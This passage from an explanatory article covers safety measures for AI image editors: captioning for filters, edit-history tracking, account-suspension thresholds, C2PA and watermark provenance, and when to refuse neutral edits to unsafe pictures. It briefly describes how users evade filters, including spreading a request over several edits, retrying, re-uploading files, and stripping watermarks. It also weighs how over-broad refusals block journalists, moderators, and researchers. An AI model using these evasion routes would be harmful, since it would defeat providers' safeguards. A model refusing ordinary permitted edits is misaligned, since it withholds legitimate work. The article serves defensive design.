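Developers can also try to remove a concept from a model, which researchers call concept erasure. Zhang and colleagues list it among existing approaches but didn't test it. It should help most when the generator has to create the prohibited subject, because an image editor that keeps most of the uploaded picture can preserve the subject without having learned to generate it.

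Testing such changes with a checker alone can mislead. Park and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion that steers away from unsafe themes. With human-written attack prompts, the built-in checker passed 75.8% of images from this version and 48.7% of those from the ordinary model. The higher pass rate may reflect tamer images rather than weaker protection, and someone has to look at the images to find out.

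### Checking captions, earlier edits and accounts

Running the caption of an uploaded image through the prompt filter only works if the caption mentions the unsafe content. Piao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL typically left explicit details out when it described unsafe pictures, which they attribute to its safety training. They had a more permissive model restore the details before using the captions to train their guard. The guard scored 67 on UnsafeBench with the restored details and 53 without them. That experiment was about training, but it suggests that a captioner that omits explicit details would give a filter poor evidence. The provider should test its captioner on violating pictures and count how often the captions mention the offending part.

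Recording which image each result came from would help when users spread a harmful request over several edits, because the provider could compare the newest version with the first upload as well as with the previous version. When reviewers find a violating image, they could also use the record to identify other images to check.

A provider loses track of a picture's edit history when a user downloads the picture and uploads it again as a new file, or moves to another company's editor. A provider might recognise its own picture from a watermark and link the new file to the earlier history. Keeping the history also means storing private photographs, or at least data derived from them, for longer than a single edit requires.

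Providers can monitor accounts to counter repeated attempts. Suppose a provider suspends an account after a fixed number of blocked requests. One user keeps trying to get a violating image past filters that catch 90% of such images. Another makes 100 harmless requests, and the filters wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. The results below assume that all errors are independent.

| Blocks before suspension | Chance that the first user gets an image through | Chance that the second user loses the account |
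|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost zero |

A limit of three stops more abuse but suspends one in twelve of these harmless users. In practice, the false suspensions would fall mainly on people whose work looks suspicious, such as a doctor who edits photographs of wounds, so a person should review an account before the provider closes it. OpenAI describes such a system for biological misuse of Images 2.5. It combines automated monitoring with human reviewers and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. Reviewing past conversations can't retrieve an image a user has already saved, and anyone who runs an open model at home has no account to suspend.

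### Watermarks and C2PA metadata

OpenAI marks the images it generates in two ways. It attaches information about the picture's origin to the file as C2PA metadata, an industry standard, and it embeds an invisible watermark in the picture itself. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API.

Metadata and watermarks complement each other. Metadata can hold a readable account of how someone made the picture, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark can survive a screenshot, though heavy changes may still destroy it. Neither survives a caption round trip. The second generator may add its own mark, but that would correctly identify only that generator, not the original picture.

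These marks show where an image came from but not whether its content is harmful. A harmless picture of a lighthouse and a violating image generated by the same product can carry the same kind of mark, while a photograph of a real assault may carry no AI mark. The mark on Mia's clown picture would also look the same whether she or her colleague had requested it, unless the company had added a record of who asked and who agreed.

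Provenance marks can't replace an output classifier, but they help once a picture is in circulation. A newspaper can check whether a photograph came from a generator, and a company can check whether its own product made a picture that someone has reported. A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a mark that is present, because open models may not add one and people can remove it. Labelling also does little for the person shown in a fake intimate image, who is harmed when it circulates even if everyone knows it is fake.

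### Should an editor refuse neutral edits to unsafe pictures?

All these defences require someone to decide what to block, and neutral edits are the hardest case. Yang and colleagues favour refusing them but accept that this is debatable.

The argument for refusing to edit an image is that a clearer picture is easier to spread. The edited copy may also no longer match a list of known prohibited images, so the provider may help someone evade another company's filter. The case for refusing is overwhelming for sexual abuse material depicting children, which a consumer image editor has no good reason to process.

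Refusals block more legitimate uses when images involve violence or hate. A journalist may need to brighten a photograph of a massacre, and a moderator may need to enlarge a symbol to identify it. People who document abuse have similar needs.

Any photo program can brighten or crop a picture, so an image generator's refusal to do so seldom stops the picture from spreading or a journalist from working. Arguments for and against refusing such simple adjustments can therefore overstate the stakes. An image generator matters more when it does something ordinary software can't, such as restoring lost detail or drawing a new version of the scene. Restored detail may be invented, which makes it risky for news and evidence. It would make sense to be stricter about restoring and redrawing than about brightness.

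Requests to make an image less harmful are easier to decide, because the provider can check the result and has little reason to withhold a picture that no longer breaks its policy. But an input-image check like OpenAI's, which stops generation if any input violates the policy, would block a request to blur a violating photograph, even if the result would be safe. An exception would require the provider to run one generation for each such request and rely on the output classifier to catch failed edits and users who lied about an edit's purpose.

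Safety research needs these edits too. Piao and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana to edit the unsafe pictures in their benchmark, which they could not have done if it refused every unsafe upload. Correcting the possible flaw in their training set would also require running unsafe pictures through the editor, with neutral edits that leave them unsafe. A provider could allow this for approved researchers and offer similar access to newsrooms and moderation teams, but it would have to verify who they are.
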